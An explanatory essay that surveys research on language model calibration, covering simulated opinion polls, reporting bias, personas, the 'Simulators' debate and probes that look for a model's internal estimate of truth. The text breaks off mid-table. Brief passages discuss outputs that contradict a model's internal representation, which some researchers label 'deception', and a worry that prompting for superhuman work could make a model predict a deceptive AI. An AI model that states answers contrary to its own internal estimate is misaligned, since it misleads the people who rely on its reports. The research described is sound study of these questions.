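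For opinion polls, Kang and colleagues had base models generate about 10,000 life stories in reply to prompts such as "Tell me about yourself". They estimated each narrator's age, education and other traits by asking the model, matched the narrators to real respondents, and placed each story before the poll questions. In a 2016 Pew poll on food and medicine, the base Llama 3 70B model's answers had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.227 from the human answers when the prompt contained one of these stories, and 0.254 when it contained a short factual biography. The post-trained version's distances were between 0.413 and 0.462, so the choice of model mattered much more than the kind of biography.

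Two random halves of the human sample were 0.057 apart, and even the best result was about four times that distance. Kang used only six to eight questions from each poll. The comparison also does not include a random-answer baseline, so part of the base model's advantage might come from spreading its answers more evenly, as in the census tests.

### Opinions that a model can describe but not reproduce

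In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) used three methods to get opinion distributions from post-trained models: reading the token probabilities, asking the model to write out the percentages, and asking it to write a sequence of 30 answers as if 30 people had replied. The questions covered American opinions, international opinions and interest in particular books.

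Their error measure adds up the absolute differences between the model's distribution and the human one and halves the total. For the invented poll above, the error is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2.

| Model | Written percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

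Assigning every option the same probability gave an error of 0.363. The token probabilities had a larger error than this for all three models, while the written percentages had a smaller one. A study that looked only at token probabilities would therefore have underestimated how well these models can describe what people think.

Similarly, when the prompt stated a coin's bias, the models' token probabilities for heads were far from the stated chance, but the percentages they wrote were much closer to it. Adjusting the temperature reduced GPT-4's error on opinions from 0.550 to 0.273, so much of that error came from token probabilities that were too extreme. The same adjustment barely helped Llama. All these models had gone through post-training, so the results don't show that a base model's token probabilities have the same fault.

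On exam questions, the percentages a model wrote were usually a poor measure of its confidence. Written percentages may work better for opinions because newspapers constantly publish poll results, whereas little has been written about how often a particular model's answers are right. The percentages still weren't very accurate by survey standards. On the two question sets where people also guessed how a group would answer, GPT-4's error was 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people, who are known to be bad at guessing what their political opponents think.

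A later study, *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 models on three surveys and found that written percentages were usually, though not always, the closest to human answers. It then used real survey answers to learn a correction for each model's percentages. The correction raised alignment by an average of 16.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and one to ten example distributions could be enough to learn it.

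Some of that improvement may have come from discarding the models' answers. In the main World Values Survey results for prompts that didn't describe the respondent, nine of the 15 corrected scores were exactly 80.3, although they came from four different models. This would happen if the correction often turned different answers into the same flat distribution. A flat distribution can score well on this measure, as the invented poll shows.

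### Why text is not a poll

Kang's argument for base models assumes that the training text represents the people whom researchers want to simulate. A good polling company tries to make its sample representative by choosing respondents carefully, counting each person once, and giving more weight to groups with too few respondents. Training text comes from whoever chose to write, and people who wrote more make up more of it.

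Suppose 600 people in a town support a new road and 400 oppose it. Over a month, each supporter posts one comment about it and each opponent posts three. The opponents write 1,200 of the 1,800 comments, so a language model perfectly calibrated to this text would assign a 33% probability to a comment being supportive, while a perfect poll would show 60% support.

As with reporting bias, more text of the same kind wouldn't correct this. Describing the writer in the prompt can help with differences between groups, but not with disagreement within a group between people who write and people who don't. Polls also have errors. Santurkar and colleagues note that respondents in the Pew surveys may have given answers they thought would look good.

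### The same question in different languages

Language can divide writers in a similar way. Britain governs the Falkland Islands, which Argentina claims as the Malvinas. Suppose, using invented figures, that writers name Britain as the owner in 90% of English passages about who owns the islands and in 20% of Spanish ones. A perfect text model would give Britain a probability of 0.9 in English and 0.2 in Spanish. Both probabilities are calibrated to text, but they describe different sets of writers.

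Who governs the Falkland Islands is a factual question, and a well-informed text model should give the correct answer in both English and Spanish. Who ought to own them depends on disputed law and value judgements. A question such as "Whose islands are they?" could mean either. The name used in the question gives the model a further clue, because someone who writes "Malvinas" in English is more likely to support Argentina's claim.

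Asking a model questions in another language doesn't always make its answers match those of that language's speakers. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, put 2,556 questions from international surveys to a post-trained Anthropic model. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked in Russian, its answers were still closer to those of Americans than to those of Russians. Asking in Chinese or Turkish didn't make its answers match those of speakers of those languages either.

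Most of the model's pre-training text was in English, and the people who rated its answers were mainly North American. Either could explain why the language of the question mattered so little. Durmus and colleagues report that the amount of training with human ratings had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled, which is some reason to think the pre-training text was the cause. But they tested only one model, and a base model trained on more Russian text might behave differently.

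In one survey question, respondents had to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The economy was the choice of 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians, so no single probability could match all three countries. The model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%.

### Opinion or evidence as the target

Someone testing a survey on simulated people needs their opinions to be spread as real people's are, including the mistaken ones. Some of the simulated people should believe that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, for example, because some real people do. Kang makes the same case for simulated users, since an assistant that has practised only with polite, well-informed ones may not be ready for real people.

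Someone deciding whether to stop cracking their knuckles needs the answer that the evidence supports, and TruthfulQA scores answers by this standard. On an open question, the best-supported answer may be a probability, such as a 30% chance that a treatment works. Polls and counts of web pages don't measure that probability.

Both targets require a choice that the data can't settle. A developer has to decide whose opinions the model should match or, if the target is the evidence, who should judge it, which is difficult when experts disagree. Santurkar and colleagues don't recommend OpinionQA as a target. They warn that a model that perfectly matched human opinion could reproduce human biases, and that no model can match Democrats and Republicans on abortion at the same time.

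Questions of value are even harder. If moral truths exist, most people could be wrong about them, as they can be about medicine. If none exist, the "best-supported" answer can only mean the one best supported by some standard of argument, which the two sides may not share.

A language model's written answer can often cover both what people believe and what is true. For example, it can report that most people in a country believe a claim and then explain why the evidence is against it. A single probability for "yes" can't do both, so anyone who uses one has to decide beforehand whether it should measure how common the belief is or how likely the claim is to be true.

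## Fictional settings and personas in prompting experiments

A model can answer the knuckle question differently in a medical quiz than in a casual conversation, because the words before a question change whose text the model is predicting. A fictional setting or a named speaker can have the same effect.

### How an opening changes the author mixture

A new context changes the weight of each kind of author in the author mixture. By Bayes' rule, each new weight is that kind's prior share multiplied by how often its texts begin with that context, rescaled so that the weights total 1.

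Suppose informed authors write 40% of the texts about knuckle cracking, and half of their texts open in the style of a medical journal, compared with 5% of other authors' texts.

| Authors | Share before | Open like a journal | Product | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informed | 40% | 50% | 0.20 | 87% |
| Others | 60% | 5% | 0.03 | 13% |

The products add up to 0.23, so the informed share rises to 0.20/0.23, about 87%. If informed authors write that knuckle cracking causes arthritis 10% of the time and the others write it 90% of the time, the probability that the text repeats the myth falls from 0.58 to 0.20. It falls because the opening makes informed authors more likely, even though it contains no evidence about joints.

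The size of the change depends on how rarely uninformed authors write this way. If sellers of joint supplements imitated journals, so that 30% of uninformed texts had such an opening, the informed share would rise only to 53% and the myth would still have a probability of 0.48.

The same steps work for fiction. Suppose 40% of texts about vampires are horror stories, and half of those stories open on a stormy night with something scratching at the window. Only 1% of the other texts open like that. Horror stories with this opening then make up 20% of all the texts, and other texts with it make up 0.6%, so a text that opens this way has a 97% chance of being a horror story. If garlic drives the vampire away in 80% of the stories, and 5% of the other texts say that garlic works, the opening raises the probability that the text will say so from 0.35 to 0.78. This is the correct prediction of the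 text, even though the claim is false in the real world.

### Answers from fiction

Some questions in TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions, have popular answers that come from stories. Lin and colleagues report that when they asked GPT-3 for a reasonable defence if you suspect that someone is a vampire in real life, its answer was to invite them into your home and then stake them. When they asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, its answer was the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction.

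Nothing in the quiz-style default prompt suggested a story, and the vampire question even included the words "in real life". The word "vampire" was probably a strong enough clue on its own, because most people who write about fighting vampires are telling a story or describing a legend, and few of them say that vampires don't exist.

A model can also take on the identity of its likely author. When asked whether it was an artificial intelligence, the base model GPT-J answered that it was not, which would have been true of nearly everyone who wrote its training text.

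Lin and colleagues think answers about vampires are very unlikely to fool anyone. When they excluded the questions on fiction, proverbs, myths and matters of taste, the models still did poorly.

### Simulated characters or predicted text

The 2022 essay "Simulators", by the pseudonymous writer Janus, compared a base model to a simulation of physics and the characters in its text to things inside the simulation. The comparison separates the model from the character, so a base model that writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying and can be predicting the text very well.

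Andreas made a similar proposal the same year. If a text has just said that rutabagas are sentient, a model that predicts the evidence that comes next has to predict what else a person with that belief would think, however rare the belief is. In one of the paper's examples, which used a post-trained model, someone called Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt said that Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When it said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect.

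Andreas also took the small network trained on the imaginary encyclopedia and set its internal state to the average for one kind of author. The network then wrote that kind of author's propositions 89% of the time. At least in this toy case, the network's estimate of the author controlled what it wrote.

Critics replied that the model predicts text and that talk of simulation can mislead. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, a post from February 2023, argues that a prediction covers everyone who might have written the passage, so it doesn't correspond to any one character. Its example is a news story that begins with the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. An OpenAI model put the probability that the story came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, at about 90%, but it presumably couldn't identify which of the paper's writers wrote it. Defenders of "Simulators"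 answered in the comments that they had always pictured a spread of possible worlds that narrows as the text goes on.

The post's other objection is that good prediction doesn't guarantee realistic writing. If a model were changed to always give a 1% probability to a marker that never occurs in human text, its log loss would rise by only about 0.01 per token. But if the model wrote 1,000 tokens, the marker would almost certainly appear, and the training text doesn't determine what should follow it. A model can therefore be nearly calibrated on human text and still drift away from realistic writing when it continues its own text.

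In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, Beth Barnes recommends thinking about what the training data contains. If a prompt asks for the result of an expensive experiment that nobody has run, a model may predict what someone would have made up, because a passage reporting such a result would most likely be made up. Barnes also gave a model the title of a blog post without its text and asked what the post contained about the history of its field. The model described a history section in some detail. Web pages often lose their main text during data collection, so questions about missing text are probably common in training data.

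In the clearest example, *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, another post from February 2023, asked ChatGPT to review nonexistent films in the voices of famously truthful characters, such as Spock from *Star Trek*. A simulated Spock should admit to not having heard of the film, but ChatGPT wrote confident reviews. The post's explanation is that people rarely write about films they haven't seen.

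Suppose 10,000 people come across an online question about an obscure film, and 100 of them have seen it. Forty of those 100 reply with an opinion, and two of the other 9,900 reply that they haven't seen it. Because the same reporting bias leaves out nearly everyone who hasn't seen the film, opinions make up 95% of the replies, although 99% of the people have none.

Commenters defended the simulator account by saying that ChatGPT was simulating Spock in a world where the film exists, or that asking for a review implies Spock has watched it. Both replies are reasonable, but they were easier to think of after seeing the output than before. ChatGPT is also post-trained, so its reviews are only indirect evidence about base models.

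The formula for the author mixture can accommodate both accounts. One of its factors, p(answer | author, context), is how often a kind of author gives an answer in text like this, which can differ from what that author would say if asked. Truthful people who write film reviews have nearly always seen the film, so this factor is close to zero for "I haven't seen it", however honest the character is.

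### Experiments with experts and conspiracy theorists

Lin and colleagues tested personas on a base model by asking the largest GPT-3 model the TruthfulQA questions after each of five prompts and with no prompt. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative | True share of informative answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% | 11% |
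| Trivia quiz (default) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% | 25% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Online chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% | 31% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 34% |

The conspiracy prompt consisted of three questions with answers, one of which recommended crystals and psychic mediums as the best way to feel better. The professor prompt used the same trivia questions as the default prompt but presented the answers as Professor Smith's. It included instructions for the Professor to avoid myths, decline to comment when unsure, and treat each question as one about the real world.

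The conspiracy prompt provides the clearest evidence that the apparent author matters. It lowered the share of answers that were both true and informative from 18.2% to 10.9%, while the share of informative answers hardly changed. With this prompt, for example, GPT-3 generated text blaming the sweetener aspartame for cancer, autism and brain tumours. Three example answers can't have taught the model much about the subjects of 817 questions, so they must have worked mainly by changing the kind of author it was predicting.

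The evidence that a better author gives better answers is weaker. The Professor Smith persona produced slightly more true and informative answers than the default, but the difference could be due to chance, and the personas of an anonymous blogger and a stranger in a chat did slightly better. Joshi and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they fine-tuned Alpaca, with false answers carrying over to new misconceptions more clearly than true ones.

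With the Professor prompt, 34% of GPT-3's informative answers were true, compared with about 19% with the default prompt. Declining questions at random would have left that share about the same, so either GPT-3 tended to decline questions that it would have answered falsely, or the prompt also corrected some of its answers. The prompt combines a title with detailed instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what the word "Professor" contributed.

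The comparison is also slightly unfair to the default prompt, because Lin and colleagues had used it to filter the questions. On the 380 unfiltered questions, the average truth score was 0.16 for the conspiracy theorist, 0.28 for the default and 0.60 for the Professor, so the order of these three stays the same.

Later experiments mostly concern post-trained models. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) put personas into system prompts, the instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message. They tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions. Adding a persona did not improve accuracy, and each persona's effect was largely random.

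*Principled Personas* (2025) narrows the stated expertise in three steps. For a TruthfulQA question about what elephants think of humans, the prompt first tells the model it is an expert in biology, then zoology, then elephants. For a question about waking a sleepwalker, the expertise narrows from human health to sleep disorders to somnambulism.

The Bayesian calculation suggests why such labels might do little in a base model. If 6% of informed authors and 5% of the others announce that they are experts, the announcement raises the share of informed authors only from 40% to 44%. An expert's writing style is harder to fake, so it should have more effect. Zoologists seldom begin an article with "You are an expert in elephants", so the most likely source of that sentence may be somebody writing a prompt.

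A persona may work quite differently in a post-trained model. Developers train these models to follow instructions and give good answers with or without a persona, so there is less for a persona to improve. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that models trained with human feedback predict text consistently worse than the base models they came from, even after retraining on text prediction. Their responses to a persona are therefore a poor guide to how a base model's author mixture would change.

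None of these experiments measured how a persona affects a base model's calibration. The closest evidence on confidence comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that post-trained models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own than when it appeared to be a user's.

### Prompting for a better author

If the context determines whose text a model predicts, a user could try to describe a context in which only an excellent author would be writing. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) defend a careful version of this idea. They compare the whole process that turns events in the world into training text to a camera, and treat a language model as a predictor of what the camera would record. The prompt supplies words the camera has already recorded, and the model predicts what else it would record.

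A prompt can include a paper's claim to be correct, but it can't guarantee that the claim is true. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.) The model wrote that there was no single solution, as most articles with such a title would. When the researchers added the words "ARC Technical Report", the name of a research group's publications, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. They point out that this shows only that the model was predicting an article that claims to have solved the problem. The article might not contain the model's best attempt at a solution.

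A textbook that promises the definitive answer to an unsolved problem could also be fiction, such as an April Fools' joke. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding more observations to the prompt, such as reviews by other experts, reports in reliable newspapers, and the book still being online on days other than 1 April. By Bayes' rule, each observation raises the odds that the textbook is serious, as long as it would be less likely if the textbook were a joke. They also suggest marking every training document with its date and web address, so that a prompt could specify a source instead of imitating its style. This would work only if the labels were nearly always genuine.

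Even a perfect choice of author can't take the probability of a myth below the rate at which the most reliable kind of author repeats it, because the probability of an answer in the mixture is a weighted average over the authors, and choosing an author only changes the weights. In the cholera example, asking for the most eminent physician in London wouldn't help if eminent physicians also blamed bad air, and no other author of the time could have looked up a cause that nobody knew.

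Hubinger and colleagues hope to get better text than people can write today by prompting a model for text from the future. A good enough model might predict what researchers would write after another 20 years of study. But their tests suggested that models of the time didn't do this. When they asked a post-trained model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often said yes for an article dated before 2022 and no for the same article with a later date. They tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. If so, a prompt dated 2050 would produce what people today would write if they were pretending it was 2050.

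Asking a model for work that seems too good for a human also makes a human author less likely. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a request for superhuman research would likewise make a model predict the writing of an AI, possibly a deceptive one. They think careful prompting can at best get a model to do what some conceivable person or group could do.

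### Outplaying the players in the training data

The best-known case of models outperforming the people they imitate also comes from chess. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small models to predict the next move in records of online games between players rated below a set limit. The models were given the moves and results but not the rules. One model learned from players rated up to 1,000, and another from players rated up to 1,300. Both played at about 1,500.

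The models beat the best player in their training data only when they played at a temperature close to zero, which means nearly always choosing the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a model that matches the players' move probabilities exactly and samples from them can't beat the best player, because its expected result is an average of theirs.

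Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the winning move, and the other 60% divide evenly among six different mistakes. A model calibrated to their games gives the winning move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it plays the winning move 40% of the time. Near zero, it almost always plays the winning move, because more players choose that move than any single mistake.

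If the 60% all make the same mistake, the majority answer is wrong, and a low temperature makes the model repeat that mistake every time instead of 60% of the time. The same happens with popular myths. A model that gives the mythical answer "arthritis" a probability of 0.7 will produce it in seven answers out of 10 at a temperature of 1, and in every answer at a temperature of zero. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of zero for their main TruthfulQA results.

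The details of the chess experiment support this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 23% to 30%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote removed occasional blunders. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay them. These players' moves in common positions varied less than those of weaker players, so there was less disagreement for a vote to resolve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't fully explain the gap between a 1,500 player and a 2,000 player.

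They stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts couldn't. It also doesn't make the model's probabilities more accurate predictions of the players' moves. The improvement comes from no longer sampling moves in proportion to those probabilities.

### When averaging cancels errors

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested when the same thing can happen with facts. The researchers invented a world of people and places, gave simulated experts partly wrong knowledge of it, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small base model, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts' 20%.

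Abreu and colleagues note that people who aren't experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can fail. A model can still do better than any one author if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 30% of the time, and the reverse is true of a doctor. Averaged over the two subjects, each is right 60% of the time. If each writes 90% of their text on their own subject, 84% of the statements on both subjects are correct, and a model calibrated to that text is right 84% of the time without lowering the temperature. If they write equally about both subjects, both figures fall to 60%. In the experiments, the models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they rarely wrote outside their fields.

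A model may also combine facts from different authors to answer questions that none of them could have answered alone. Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters on specialists' texts, then asked questions that needed one fact from each of two specialists. The model got 34% right, while a simple guessing rule got 20%. When the model wrote down the intermediate step, it got over 60%. But both facts were in the training text, so combining them differs from knowing the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

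Shared errors also weaken majority votes among language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions about Colombia's legal system. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but counting votes could not show which one.

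## Looking inside the model for a separate estimate of truth

Personas, low temperatures and majority votes work with the text that a model writes. A model might write the common answer while its internal state contains a separate estimate of what is true. This estimate could develop in training because distinguishing true passages from false ones helps a model predict text. If researchers could read the estimate, they might get the right answer about cracking knuckles from a base model that gives "arthritis" a probability of 0.7.

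### Probes with and without labels

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns these numbers into a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here h₁, h₂, … are the activations, w₁, w₂, … are weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers run labelled true and false statements through the model, without changing it, and look for the weights that best separate the true from the false. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements in a way that a linear probe can read.

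Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without the labels, since people may not know the right answers to hard questions. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then looks for weights that minimise the average of

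loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's probabilities that each version is true. The part in square brackets is the consistency condition, which says that a statement and its negation should have probabilities that total 1. A probe could satisfy it by always answering 0.5, so the other part penalises indecision. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25.

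Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so the method sorts the answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever assignment scored higher, though they also described a way to choose between the two without labelled data.

On 10 datasets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models' accuracy held up, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seems to have found an estimate of truth that stays accurate when the model's output gets worse. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so Burns and colleagues suspect that the prompt may have lowered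 its accuracy simply by being unusual.

The datasets covered things like the sentiment of film reviews, the topics of news articles and the endings of stories. None was a collection of popular misconceptions, so the results don't show what a probe detects when most people are wrong.

### Where probes and outputs disagree

When a probe is right and the output is wrong, the model may represent the truth internally but output something else. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) checked how often this explanation fits. They trained probes with labels on two small base models and compared them with the models' outputs on web search questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and claims written by crowd workers (CREAK). The table shows accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy from averaging the probe's and the model's probabilities, with a dash where averaging didn't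 help.

| Questions | Model | Output | Probe | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the output was uncertain. For example, the output might assign 90% probability to a false answer while the probe assigns 55% to the true one. The probe is then counted as correct, though its estimate is barely better than a coin toss. Liu and colleagues call this confabulation. They use "deception", in quotation marks and without implying intent, only for cases where the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. These cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. CREAK had a significant number, but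 it also had many cases where the probe, not the output, was wrong.

The outputs' accuracy on CREAK was close to chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed this result. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, so combining the two could help.

The probes were also much better calibrated than the outputs, but they had the unfair advantage of training on labelled examples of the same kind of question. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Much of what looks like hidden knowledge may therefore come from the probes' extra training.

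### Whose opinion a probe finds

Even a confident, accurate probe might not be measuring the model's estimate of truth. Keeping track of what each kind of author believes would help a model predict text by many authors. Its activations may therefore contain one direction for what is true, another for what most people think, and more for the views of a political group or the character who is speaking. All of these directions would satisfy the consistency condition, because someone who believes that knuckle cracking causes arthritis also rejects the claim that it doesn't.

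Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the condition is even weaker than this suggests. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an odd number of letters, a probe can reach zero loss by giving "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Such a probe contains no information about which answer is correct. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, but it does show that the loss gives no reason to expect a probe to track truth rather than whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

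This happened in their experiments when they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many probes from contrast-consistent search sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Two other unsupervised methods also picked up the word.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then attributed a randomly chosen opinion of the review to her. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have only detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the proposed answer.

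That explanation doesn't work for another experiment, in which Alice never gave an opinion on the text being classified. The prompt showed her classifying other texts by topic. She was correct except on texts about companies, which she always misclassified because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, and the rest gave the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. The other unsupervised methods stayed accurate, so the evidence that a probe can detect a simulated speaker's opinion is real but mixed.

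Prompt wording also mattered on TruthfulQA. Unsupervised probes on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model did better when the prompt included instructions for Professor Smith to avoid common myths, although these instructions don't change which answers are true.

A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right information. But such a probe may still get common misconceptions wrong. Suppose the popular view is correct for 950 of 1,000 labelled statements. A probe that tracks popular opinion would then be 95% accurate, and most researchers would conclude that it tracks truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which used probes trained with labels, acknowledges that they are likely to capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts.

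### Probes during role-play

Later experiments give conflicting results on how easily a character can change a probe's reading. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used basic science questions to fit a "factuality" direction to a post-trained Gemma 3 model. When the prompt declared an opposite day and gave a few reversed answers, scores along the direction reversed, so false answers were rated as factual. The researchers then refitted the direction with opposite-day examples included, so that it no longer depended on which answer the prompt called for.

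Even this sturdier version gave reversed readings on questions about the model's consciousness when the researchers replayed a conversation in which a chatbot comes to describe itself as conscious. Readings on the science questions stayed roughly the same. A science fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports something similar for short factual answers. It fitted a probe after a model's first answer, and the probe's readings later moved with whichever answer the model kept.

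In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much more stability. The post-trained models they tested played historical figures such as Darwin. The researchers compared probe scores for falsehoods that the figure's contemporaries believed (for example, that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves) with scores for falsehoods on the same topics that those contemporaries would have rejected. They scaled the scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones 1.

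Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers made it identify as the character 98% of the time, but raised the truth probes' score for false beliefs from the character's period by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended 14% of these beliefs, compared with 65% of the true statements from the period. A more thorough kind of character training raised the score by 0.12 and the defence rate for false beliefs to 62%. The direction that separated what people of the period believed from what they rejected was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the probes weren't simply measuring what the character would say.

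The two studies' results may differ because of their subject matter. Modern text is clear that there is no luminiferous aether, but whether a claim about the chatbot in the conversation is true depends on which chatbot the text describes.

Consistent answers aren't good evidence that a model has a settled estimate of the truth either. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, the model's accuracy on those questions fell to 33.8%.

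### True, false or neither

A probe with only the labels "true" and "false" places every statement on a scale between them, even statements the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a third category, "neither". A statement is true for the model if the model's internal knowledge supports it above some threshold, false if that knowledge supports its negation above a threshold, and neither if both levels of support are too low. With both thresholds at 0.8, a statement with support of 0.3 and a negation with support of 0.2 would count as neither.

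They object to three common assumptions:

- *Truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of one line.* A score of 0.5 might then mean that the model has no information, or that the probe doesn't work.
- *Human labels show what the model has learned.* A map shows that Bissau isn't in Congo, but the model may never have encountered Bissau.
- *The last token carries the signal.* In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the signal should appear at "Latvia", which isn't always the end of a sentence.

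Their own probe examines every token and learns separate directions for true, false and neither. It also reports a set of possible labels, made large enough to include the correct one at a chosen rate. They invented names to create statements that no model could have learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

They tested 16 models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters each, on statements about cities, medicines and word definitions. Ordinary two-way probes often labelled statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence. The three-way probe was more accurate and carried over better to new subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" were far from exact opposites. Shifting the activations along its "true" direction changed the probability of correct answers more than it changed the probability of random control words, which suggests that the models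 use this information when they predict text.

The third category helps separate ignorance from misconception, but it doesn't help with the misconception itself, because a myth that the training text strongly supports counts as true for the model by this definition. The probe still learns "true" and "false" from human labels, so its guarantee applies to agreement with those labels. It may also recognise "neither" partly from the odd names in the invented statements, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say need further checks as stand-ins for real gaps in knowledge.

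### Comparing likelihoods after "true" and "false"

Another approach leaves the activations alone and uses only output probabilities. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measure how likely a model is to produce a statement y after "The following statement is factually true:" and again after "The following statement is factually false:". If q₁(y) and q₀(y) are these likelihoods, then

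evidence = ln q₁(y) − ln q₀(y)

p(true) = σ(evidence + ln(π₁/π₀))

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of true and false statements expected in the test. With equal shares, the last term is zero. This is Bayes' rule, with the model's likelihoods in place of the real frequencies of true and false statements. In practice, the researchers divide the evidence by the number of tokens and average it over five wordings of the prompts.

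The point of the subtraction is that a familiar statement is likely after either prompt. Here are three invented cases, with log-likelihoods per token.

| Statement | After "true" | After "false" | Evidence | p(true) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
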